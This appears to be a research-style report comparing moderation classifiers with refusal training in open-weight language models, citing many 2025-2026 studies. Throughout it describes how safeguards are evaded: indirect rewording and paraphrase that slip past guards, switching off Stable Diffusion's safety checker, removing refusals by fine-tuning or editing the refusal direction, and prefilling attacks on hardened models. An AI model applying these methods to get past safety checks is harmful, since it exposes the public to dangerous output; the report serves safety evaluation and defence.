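Operators can catch more requests by loosening the classifier's threshold. At thresholds that flagged 10% of harmless prompts, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344 requests, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Few operators could accept flagging that many harmless prompts.

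Three monitors that read Gemma's internal activations did no better, each catching 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. One reason is that softer wording also weakened the signal of harm in Gemma's activations, so monitors that rely on that signal tend to miss the same requests Gemma does.

### What if a guard replaced the refusals?

Karne measured how much a guard adds to a model that already refuses. The published figures also support a rough estimate, which Karne did not make, of what would happen if the guard had to work alone. Let N be the number of requests, A the number that Gemma answers, F the share of all requests that the guard flags, and R the share that it flags among those Gemma answers. The share of harmful requests that get through is then

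refusal training alone: A / N

guard alone, in front of a model that answers everything: 1 − F

both together: A × (1 − R) / N

For WildGuard and indirect wording, the three percentages are 340 / 647 = 53%, 1 − 0.54 = 46%, and 340 × (1 − 0.47) / 647 = 28%.

| Protection | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal training alone | 53% | 11% | 2% |
| WildGuard alone | 46% | 12% | 1% |
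| WildGuard and refusal training | 28% | 3% | under 1% |
| Qwen3Guard alone | 60% | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard and refusal training | 39% | 3% | under 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 41% | 26% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and refusal training | 24% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 85% | 23% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 and refusal training | 50% | 7% | 1% |

WildGuard performs about as well as Gemma's refusal training. WildGuard lets through somewhat fewer indirect requests, and the one-point difference on direct requests is too small to matter. But if an operator using both safeguards dropped the refusals, the share getting through would rise from 28% to 46% for indirect requests and from 3% to 12% for direct ones.

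Llama Guard 3 would be a poor replacement for refusal training, however directly requests are worded. OpenAI's guard catches the largest share of indirect requests but lets through about a quarter of the direct and blunt ones, which Gemma nearly always refuses. In a mix of indirect and direct harmful requests, OpenAI's guard alone would catch more than Gemma refuses only if more than about 56% were indirect. The real mix is unknown.

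The quality of the refusal training matters just as much. Karne repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which answered at least 74% of the indirect requests, 17% of the direct ones and 4% of the blunt ones. The guards classify only the prompt, so their results don't depend on the model behind them. WildGuard alone would have let through fewer requests than Qwen's refusal training at all three levels.

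### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate covers single messages in English. It also leaves out 29 requests, mostly about biology, that the rewriting model refused to rewrite, so it provides little evidence about biological weapons.

Nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the guards. A determined attacker could reword a request until it passed, and people do find indirect wording on their own. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, Sharma and colleagues found that innocent-sounding paraphrase was one of the two main strategies that worked. One attacker replaced the name of a toxin with "protein". But many of the resulting answers scored higher than their usefulness warranted.

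Two of the assumptions bias the comparison, one against each method. The "guard alone" rows assume that a stripped model always complies and that every answer does harm. A real stripped model would sometimes give a useless answer, so those rows probably overstate the harm. The "refusal training alone" row counts a request as answered if any of eight attempts succeeded, which overstates how often refusal training fails when someone asks only once.

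The guards might also do better if they could check replies. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), most guards judged the same test cases more accurately when they were presented as replies rather than prompts. WildGuard's score rose by 0.32 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cases were written scenarios, so the gain on real chatbot replies could be quite different.

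The most serious gap is that Karne did not measure Gemma's false alarm rate, the share of WildChat prompts it refuses. If Gemma refuses 3% of them, a fair test would let the guards flag 3% too, and they would catch more harmful requests. The guards' 1% rate also did not hold on harmless prompts from a different collection, where the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%.

### A comparison with equal false alarms

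In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared the guard with the models' own refusals. They gave 15 open-weight models 1,712 harmful prompts disguised with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tricks, and 536 harmless prompts that looked suspicious. For each model, they set the guard's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

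The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, the weakest of Karne's four guards, caught 39.5% of the harmful prompts at the same false-positive rate. On these figures, even that guard could replace refusal training and catch slightly more harmful prompts.

But the refusal figure is probably far too low. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. A check of 135 replies to harmful prompts, all labelled as answers by this method, found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

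If the proportion of 13 in 135 held for all the replies, the median model would have given harmful help on about 68% × 13 / 135 ≈ 7% of the harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 would have let about 60% of them through to a stripped model. Refusal training would then be a much better safeguard than the classifier, unless the stripped model also gave mostly useless answers.

Karne's results are less exposed to this problem because a language model judged whether each reply helped. When human reviewers disagreed with that judge, they usually considered the reply more helpful.

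### Tests on models that refuse very little

The most direct test would put a guard in front of a model stripped of its refusal training and compare it with the original. Neither Karne nor Mishra and colleagues did this, and Anthropic's published results leave out the same combination. Some researchers have come close by using models that refuse very little.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests a classifier called Jev, which returns a probability that a prompt is harmful. On its own, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts (73%). With Jev blocking every prompt that scored 0.5 or more, it answered 17 (2.4%).

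The model's own refusals contributed only a little to that improvement. Jev alone blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts, so the model would have answered only 22 (3.1%) even if it had refused nothing. This is good evidence that a classifier can block most harmful requests even when the model behind it refuses few of them.

The prompts were fairly easy, though. Most came from AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, and Jev missed only 3 of those 520. It missed 19 of the 200 harmful prompts from XSTest, which tests whether a system can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. It also blocked 24 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, or nearly 10%. Cognetti and Krishnamachari did not test indirect rewrites like Karne's.

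Another, less strict design blocked only prompts scoring at least 0.9 and checked the replies to prompts scoring between 0.3 and 0.9. It refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts instead of 10.8%, but answered 5.6% of the harmful ones. The reply check was weak, perhaps because Jev received the reply without the prompt. Six of the 13 replies it blocked were safe.

Guards can also miss harmful material that a user includes in an innocent task. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested this with 94 pieces of hateful content. When the researchers surrounded the content with harmless text, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo still gave harmful responses more than 30% of the time with the original Llama Guard in place. The paper concludes that outside screening cannot replace a model's own judgement. But the models' refusal training failed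 on the same inputs, so the test is better evidence for improving both safeguards than for preferring one.

### Which part of the system did the refusing?

A model with a guard may look safe because of the guard, because of its own refusals, or because of both. Most published results give only the total. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, so they could count the guard's fixed messages and the model's own refusals separately:

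guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

They tested WildGuard with two open-weight models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B.

| What WildGuard could read | Blocked by WildGuard, per 100 prompts | Refused by the model, per 100 prompts | WildGuard's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only a placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
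| The disguised text that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The middle row shows the realistic case for disguised text. WildGuard stopped fewer than a third of those prompts, which is less than the models' own refusals stopped. If WildGuard were guarding a model whose refusals had been removed, about 70 of every 100 disguised prompts would get past it, although some of the model's answers might be useless.

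No real operator could achieve the result in the last row, because the guard receives the message before anyone has decoded it. Zhang and colleagues found that common testing software can accidentally give a defence the plain request instead of the disguised one, because it stores only one version of each prompt. Published scores for guards against disguised attacks may therefore be too high. For one other defence, the largest benefit the researchers measured fell from 63 percentage points to 3 when the defence received only what an attacker would send.

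Some classifiers also miss harmful requests that arrive as images. WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests when they arrived as text, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. When the researchers sent the same words as pictures, neither guard blocked any of them, or any harmless images, because neither guard receives images. A guard that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 requests, whether they arrived as text or as pictures.

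How much a guard matters depends on the model it protects. Without a guard, 6% of the image attacks succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused most of the requests by itself, and 60% succeeded against Pixtral-12B, which was much more willing to answer. Adding a text-only guard to Pixtral left the rate at 59% or 61%, depending on the guard, while the one guard that could read images cut it to 2%. The 2% is one of the best results for a guard protecting a permissive model, but the other results show that a guard that can't read images can leave such a model almost completely unprotected against image attacks. An operator who tests the guard with a model that refuses well might not notice this problem.

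### Why safeguards miss the same requests

How much two safeguards achieve together depends on how far their misses overlap. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful requests that two safeguards miss, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated, so that the rates simply multiply, and positive if the safeguards tend to miss the same requests.

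In Karne's experiment, Gemma's refusals missed 53% of the indirect requests and WildGuard missed 46%. If the misses were independent, 24% of these requests would have got past both, but 28% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.15. Among direct requests, 3% got past both, more than twice the 1.3% expected if the misses were independent. Combining the two safeguards still helps a great deal, and the overlap in their misses matters only when both are used.

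Combining monitors did not help much either. Karne tested the four guards and three activation monitors in all 21 pairs, blocking a request if either member flagged it. With the total false-positive rate held at 1%, the best pair missed 163 of the 344 requests that had been answered when worded more softly. OpenAI's guard alone missed 153. Each monitor in a pair needs a stricter threshold to keep total false positives down, and the stricter thresholds lost more catches than the second monitor added. Averaging the scores of WildGuard and OpenAI's guard cut the misses to 133, but no other pair beat the best single guard this way.

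Safeguards that work differently may overlap less. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%. Yang expresses this as the number of independent safeguards that would do equally well. When two safeguards have the same miss rate p and together miss a share P, this number is

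n = ln P / ln p

The two judges together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent safeguards (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3), so the second judge added about a third of one. Combining a judge with a set of fixed text-matching rules gave a joint miss rate of 1.3%, almost exactly the product of their individual miss rates, so that pair was equivalent to about two independent safeguards.

No attacker was trying to evade these checks, and someone who knows fixed rules can easily evade them. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set drawn from less familiar areas. They would probably do little against Karne's indirect requests, which avoid the words that would trigger a rule.

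The reason the misses overlap is less clear. One possibility is that some requests are easier to get past any safeguard. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards on an older model, Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests. The guard model blocked nearly everything. Among the other safeguards, the correlation between any two safeguards' failures was between 0.49 and 0.65. Two separate runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a similar correlation, 0.62, so much of the apparent overlap could have come from the requests and the attack.

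Request difficulty explained 71% of the association on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama 2, which refuses more. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined. Neither study could identify the cause of the rest, which might be something the safeguards share, or a feature of the test requests or the grading. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest changing the underlying model while keeping the safeguards the same. Comparing a model with its stripped version would be one way to do that.

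Karne has more direct evidence for one cause of the overlap, sensitivity to wording. Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's activations differ between blunt and indirect requests, then added that difference to the activations while the guard processed indirect requests. The text stayed the same, but the share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. Even a difference calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne tested only one guard, so the results do not show how much of the overlap between other safeguards has the same cause.

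Attackers can sometimes get past a guard model by rewording a harmful request. Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack added framing sentences around the request. It succeeded 74% of the time on Vicuna without a safeguard, but only 3% of the time against the guard model. In their second attack, another language model rewrote the request itself to look harmless. This attack made far fewer attempts, and the guard barely lowered its success rate, from 22% to 19%. An operator who tested only the first attack would have overestimated the guard.

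### Training a guard to ignore wording

Karne also tried to fix Qwen3Guard by training it on 450 of the harmful requests, then tested it on the other 197. The table shows its results on the indirect test requests that Gemma had answered, and its false alarms on two kinds of harmless prompts.

| Extra training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
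|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training the guard on harmful requests in all three wordings brought recall to 98%. But its training data included indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it began to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings largely fixed this, and recall fell only to 89%.

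The retrained guard still flagged some harmless prompts because they contained alarming words. To fix this, Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, taken from OR-Bench, a test set for over-refusal. This barely reduced the false alarms and wiped out the guard's gains on unfamiliar test sets. Many of the added prompts were indirectly worded, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a request was safe. The last version in the table used more carefully matched examples and halved the false alarms, but it caught fewer harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments.

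A guard retrained this way might be a much better replacement for Gemma's refusals. The untrained guards caught the indirect requests that Gemma refuses at least as often as those it answers. If the same holds for the retrained guard, then with 89% recall it would let at most 11% of indirect requests through to a model that answers everything. Refusal training alone lets 53% through.

That figure is optimistic because the test and training requests came from the same sources and the same model rewrote both. On 24 unfamiliar test sets, the version with 89% recall caught an average of 55% of harmful prompts, up from 44% before the training. It caught only 36% of those reworded to be persuasive, up from 8%.

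The method also worked on Llama Guard 3, but with more false positives. Recall on the answered indirect requests rose from 5% to about 90%, but the guard then flagged 30% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. The matched examples and the penalty reduced that to 13%. Karne suggests that operators adapt a guard by rewriting harmful and harmless requests from their own traffic, so that each style of wording appears in both groups.

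## What happens to each safeguard once the weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither safeguard stops a determined operator. The operator can run the model without a moderation classifier, and can remove most of the model's refusals with a little further training or a direct edit to the weights. The safeguards differ more when the operator runs the model as published or retrains it for a harmless purpose.

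### Leaving out the filter

Somebody who wants unfiltered output doesn't have to defeat a filter. They can use software that never runs it.

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used open-weight models for generating images from text. The official software included a "safety checker", which converted each finished picture into a list of numbers and compared it with stored lists for a few forbidden concepts. If the list was too close to one of them, the software withheld the picture. Users soon shared instructions for switching the checker off with a small change to the code, and some popular programs for running the model did not use it.

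The checker also missed some harmful images when people left it on. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) and found that it covered only sexual content, so violent pictures passed. Because the release gave the forbidden concepts only as numbers, operators who wanted a safe service could not easily tell what the checker would miss.

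Modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. A missing checker can explain only part of this, because people have also trained such models further to produce this material.

Casper and colleagues leave output filters out of their list of safeguards with "distinct implications" for open-weight models. The list covers only safeguards that work for an open release and are not trivial to disable, and filters are trivial to disable. But they also leave out ordinary refusal training and include only training designed to resist tampering, so the list doesn't support preferring refusals to filters. They also say that filters can be very valuable to release alongside open weights.

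Tse and colleagues, who work at the social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, agree that guard models are trivial to bypass. They still expect these models to help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers a starting point for their own safety systems.

There is a strong case that a bundled filter prevents accidents, because an operator who wants a safe product has no reason to remove it. It deters deliberate misuse less reliably. Stable Diffusion users who couldn't program could still follow someone else's instructions for removing the safety checker, or install a program without it. A bundled filter probably deters unskilled users only until an easy unfiltered version becomes available.

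### Taking out the refusals

Someone who downloads the model can't leave out its refusal training, because it is part of the same weights that produce the rest of the model's output. But refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing. One way is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliant answers. Another is to find the "refusal direction" in the model's internal activity and edit the weights to suppress it, which requires no training.

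Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the effect of both methods on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They asked each model 283 questions about biological weapons and recorded how often it complied. They also gave it a multiple-choice test of related but harmless biology, to estimate how much it knew. Multiplying the two results gives a rough measure of danger:

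effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × test accuracy

The table shows the results for Llama. "Further training" here means training on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

| Model size (parameters) | Complied as released | Complied after further training | Complied after direct edit | Effective capability, as released | Effective capability, after further training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
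| 1 billion | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 3% | 80% | not tested | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The further training took only one server with eight graphics processors, even for the largest model. Neither method changed any of these models' test accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Accuracy rose with size, from 57% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, so removing the refusals from a larger model makes more knowledge available.

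Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the "safety gap" and conclude that it widens as models grow. The gap is 0.32 for the smallest model and 0.65 for the largest, but it doesn't rise at every step. The 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one, 0.49 against 0.53, because it already complied with 18% of the questions as released.

The multiple-choice test is a crude measure. Each question has four options, so a model that answered every question by guessing would score about 0.25. Passing the test is also much easier than giving usable instructions for a weapon. The compliance figures are better evidence here because they directly measure what the attacks changed.

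Some models have little refusal training to remove. As released, the two smallest Qwen models complied with about three-quarters of the questions. Cognetti and Krishnamachari protected one of these, the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a classifier. The 72-billion-parameter version complied with 21% as released, 92% after further training and 98% after a direct edit. An operator who chose one of the small models would depend heavily on a filter from the start.

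Removing refusal training may make the model's answers worse. On harmless trivia questions, the share of good answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 93% to 70% after the further training, but only to 92% after the direct edit. Removing a filter doesn't affect the model's answers to harmless questions, so the filter is still the easier safeguard to remove. But refusal training has only a small advantage over a filter if the attacker can make a direct edit.

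### Models hardened against tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals survive further training. One method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, links harmful and ordinary skills so that training the model to give harmful answers damages its general abilities.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests both methods against attacks that involve no further training. These attacks either edit the refusal direction out of the weights or start the model's reply with a few compliant words for it to continue. The paper reports that they raised the attack success rate against hardened models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

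The direct edit was usually the stronger attack. The table shows its effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model across three sets of harmful prompts.

| Test set | Ordinary refusal training | Hardened with SEAM | Hardened with TAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

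The TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of the HarmBench prompts before any attack, which contradicts the "below 10%" in the paper's summary. The rate after the attack is uncertain because the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same experiment. SEAM's results have no such conflict and are clearly bad.

The success rates also reflect many attempts, because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 differently edited copies of a model and counted a prompt as answered if any copy gave a harmful reply. When they used separate prompts to choose ten edits in advance, the rate against SEAM was still 70% to 96%. A real attacker would probably prefer to run one copy. With a single chosen edit, the rate was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench.

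TAR did make the attack less effective on BeaverTails, where 26% of prompts got harmful answers, compared with 85% for the ordinary model. So hardening can help, even though these two methods were designed for a different attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that further training on fewer than 100 examples can also undo attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

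### Losing refusals by accident

Many operators retrain an open-weight model to suit their own work, a process called *fine-tuning*. A shop might train one on past conversations with customers. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even if nothing in the new training data is harmful.

To simulate this, Dombrowski and colleagues trained the same Llama models on small sets of safe examples and repeated the questions about biological weapons.

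| Model size (parameters) | Complied as released | After 50 safe examples | After 1,000 safe examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 2% | 34% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 3% | 64% | 66% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 74% | 86% |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 18% | 77% | 66% |
| 405 billion | 3% | 60% | 77% |

The 8-billion-parameter model complied slightly more often after 50 safe examples than after 51 harmful ones. This is especially surprising because many of the safe examples were refusals of harmful requests. Others gave a harmless answer to a loaded question, such as one asking why people from a certain region have poor morals. Those examples may have taught the models to answer questions they would previously have refused, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

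Ordinary fine-tuning may do less damage to safeguards. The toolkit automatically searches for effective training settings, because small changes in settings can determine whether safeguards survive. A shop that chose its settings for good customer service might keep more of the model's refusals. It would still have to test them, because a model that answers customers well may or may not refuse questions about biological weapons.

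Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a well-meaning operator whose fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals might publish that model or offer it as a service, which would give other people access to it.

A separate filter avoids this problem because fine-tuning the main model doesn't touch the filter's weights. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model, after 50 safe examples, sits behind a filter that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges. The share of questions that get harmful answers would then be about

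74% × (1 − 0.90) ≈ 7%

The 90% figure is invented, and nobody in the experiment ran a filter alongside the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning could change the style or language of the replies enough to make an output filter less accurate. The operator would have to retest any probe, and perhaps retrain it, because fine-tuning changes the activations it reads. An input filter that reads only the prompt should work as before.

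### What happens by default

The two safeguards have opposite defaults. Refusals stay unless somebody removes or weakens them, while a filter is absent unless somebody installs it.

| After release | Refusal training | Separate filter |
|---|---|---|
| An operator downloads the weights and changes nothing | Works as released | Absent, unless the operator's software includes one |
| An operator fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose | May weaken badly | Unchanged if installed |
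| An operator wants harmful output | Must retrain or edit the model, or download a copy that somebody else has changed | Leaves it out or switches it off |
| The developer improves the safeguard | Operators must replace the model and repeat their own fine-tuning | Operators can replace the filter alone |

A developer can make a filter the default by including it in the official software, as Stability AI did. But people often run open-weight models with other software, which may not include the filter.

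Some invented numbers show how much the default could matter among operators who want a safe model. Suppose a refusal-trained model answers 10% of harmful requests, and careless fine-tuning raises this to 75%. A filter in front of a fully compliant model catches 90%. Let f be the share of harmful requests that go to carelessly fine-tuned models, and i the share that go to operators who have installed the filter. The shares that get harmful answers are

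refusal training alone: 0.10 + 0.65 × f

filter alone: 1 − 0.90 × i

If no operator fine-tunes carelessly, the filter must cover every request to match refusal training. If a fifth of requests go to carelessly fine-tuned models, it must cover about 86%. If all of them do, 28% is enough. A filter that is as accurate as refusal training in a laboratory could therefore do much worse after release because many operators never install it. It could also do better if most operators fine-tune carelessly and most install filters.

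The calculation leaves out operators who want harmful output. For them, the default affects only how much trouble it takes to remove a safeguard.

### DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful comparison because it runs its own chat service and also publishes its models' weights. Chinese rules require the service to restrict political content, and DeepSeek has also trained its models to avoid some of the same subjects, which puts a second restriction in the weights themselves. These restrictions concern political speech rather than dangerous instructions, but the methods are much the same.

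Users of the app could see the first kind at work. Fortune (2025) reported in January that when someone asked about Tiananmen Square, the app began writing about the massacre, then replaced the answer with a message that the subject was beyond its scope. The model had started to answer, so something outside it must have stopped the reply.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues confirmed this by recording the data that passed between a browser and DeepSeek's servers (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). In March 2025 they sent 80 sensitive questions, each in English and two forms of written Chinese, and repeated each version five times. The service blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. The server's messages marked the blocked exchanges as stopped by a content filter.

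About 62% of DeepSeek's blocks came after the model had started to reply. For example, the question "Who is the leader of China?" could lead to a block because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name. Blocks triggered by the question happened every time, while blocks triggered by the reply were less consistent, as expected when the model's wording varies. The interrupted replies were on average almost as long as complete ones, so the user's computer had often received most of the answer before the browser hid it.

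None of this software comes with the weights. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) compared DeepSeek's R1 on the company's own service with a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. They asked both versions and six other systems 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured its average distance from the other systems' answers. They did the same with 50 questions about Meta, comparing the company's chatbot with its downloadable Llama 4 model.

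| System | Subject | Its average distance | Average for the others |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| R1 on DeepSeek's service | China | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| R1 hosted by AWS | China | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Meta AI chatbot | Meta | 0.052 | 0.027 |
| Llama 4, hosted by AWS | Meta | 0.030 | 0.034 |

The distances mean little by themselves, but only the companies' own services stood out. Two language models also graded the answers on a ten-point scale from factual to openly censored. They scored DeepSeek's service a median of six or seven points higher than the other systems on the China questions, while the AWS copy was no more evasive than the rest. On sensitive questions about the United States, the two versions of R1 were nearly indistinguishable. Because the gap was specific to China, a general difference in quality between the two services is an unlikely explanation.

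Arbabi and Kerschbaum could not tell what caused the gap. DeepSeek might have used a filter, given the model hidden instructions, or run slightly different weights. A filter that only blocks replies probably isn't the whole explanation. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent 646 politically sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's API, which Arbabi and Kerschbaum seem to have used too. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. Another 72 (11%) got an answer that contained none of the topic's key terms, even though the terms appeared in the model's written reasoning. The two studies asked different questions, but outright blocks this rare could hardly produce such a large median difference.

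The downloaded weights do have political restrictions, although the AWS result might suggest otherwise. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 still avoids sensitive subjects when people run it privately. The researchers collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 would not answer properly but that three other models accepted. In 97% of cases, R1 gave a stock answer praising or defending China's position, and in the rest it refused outright. Because the researchers kept only prompts that triggered this behaviour, their collection doesn't show how common it is.

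That selection may explain much of the apparent conflict with the AWS result. Arbabi and Kerschbaum did not choose questions that R1 was known to avoid, and a median may not reflect a minority of evasive answers. Hosting software may also matter. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step in every restricted reply that Naseh and colleagues collected. A host whose software makes the model reason first might therefore get fewer stock answers from the same weights, though neither study tested this.

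Trained-in restrictions can also pass from one model to another. Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on different mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's service and Anthropic's Claude. The more DeepSeek answers the mixture contained, the further the model's answers moved from those of other systems, and the change was detectable after a single pass through the data. A company that trains its model on another service's replies could therefore pick up some of that service's restrictions without running its filter. The transfer isn't always reliable. Fortune reported that censorship was much less consistent in the smaller models DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

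The restrictions in R1's weights were about as easy to remove as other refusals. Naseh and colleagues got past them in about 98% of cases on a copy they ran themselves. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), other groups fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the questions it had avoided, producing versions that refused fewer political questions and could still reason well. People outside DeepSeek can't change the filter on its hosted service, but they can avoid it by running the weights elsewhere.

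## Who can still run a filter after release?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't filter what other people do with their copies, but many of those people rely on another company that can. They may use the model through an app, or rent it from an *inference host*, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access. They may download it from a *model hub* such as Hugging Face, or post its output on a social media platform.

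| Who | What it can see | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| App developer | Prompts, replies and accounts in its own app | Single messages or whole accounts |
| Inference host | Every prompt and reply that passes through its servers | Single requests, customers or models |
| Model hub | A model's files, name and description | Downloads from its own site |
| Platform where people post | Finished posts and the accounts behind them | Posts or accounts |

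If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer and keeps the output to themselves, none of these companies can see what they are doing.

### Free tools for app developers

An app developer controls its app much as OpenAI controls ChatGPT, so it can check every message with a guard model and ban users who misuse the app.

The developer doesn't have to build the guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever written policy the operator gives it, is free under the permissive Apache 2 licence. OpenAI released it with ROOST, a nonprofit that shares open-source safety tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the guard as a permanent shared resource. Because released weights can't be recalled, operators can keep using the guard even if its supplier changes its mind, but attackers can also download it and practise against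 it in private.

A guard like this one still needs a policy. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection or filters that block too much. In March 2026 OpenAI therefore published six ready-made policies for apps with teenage users. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. Each is a prompt that a developer can give to gpt-oss-safeguard or a similar model to filter messages as they arrive or check stored ones later.

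OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't include everything in its internal rules. Developers can adapt and translate them, and share their changes through an online community that ROOST runs. The organisation everyone.ai, which advised on the project, wrote a separate policy about chatbots that encourage teenagers to rely on them too much. A filter that judges one reply at a time could easily miss this behaviour, because each reply may be harmless by itself.

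### How many apps have a filter?

There seems to be no reliable count of how many developers use a moderation classifier with an open-weight model. The existing figures come from apps where misuse is unusually likely.

In July 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics published a study of image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven of the nine most popular tools would undress a woman in a photograph when given a plain prompt, and only 3% had any moderation, as Stan reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026). The 3% must refer to a larger group of tools, because one of nine would be 11%. The study also found that the tools could make such images of children, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). *73 % des requêtes sont à caractère sexuel*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that 73% of the requests in the study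 were sexual.

These results are bad, but the 3% figure is a poor guide to app developers in general. A company that uses an open-weight model to answer customers' questions has much more reason to install a filter than a hobbyist who makes a free image editor.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, studied websites that advertise uncensored chatbots. They identified the models behind the sites from settings pages, online discussions and network traffic, and found 52 sites that used models without effective safeguards. One was Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. Even Muah.AI bans role-play characters that involve child sexual abuse, and it has begun to remove them. Some users then wrote characters that only implied the abuse. Because Muah.AI had chosen models that would refuse very little, its own moderation had to enforce the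 ban.

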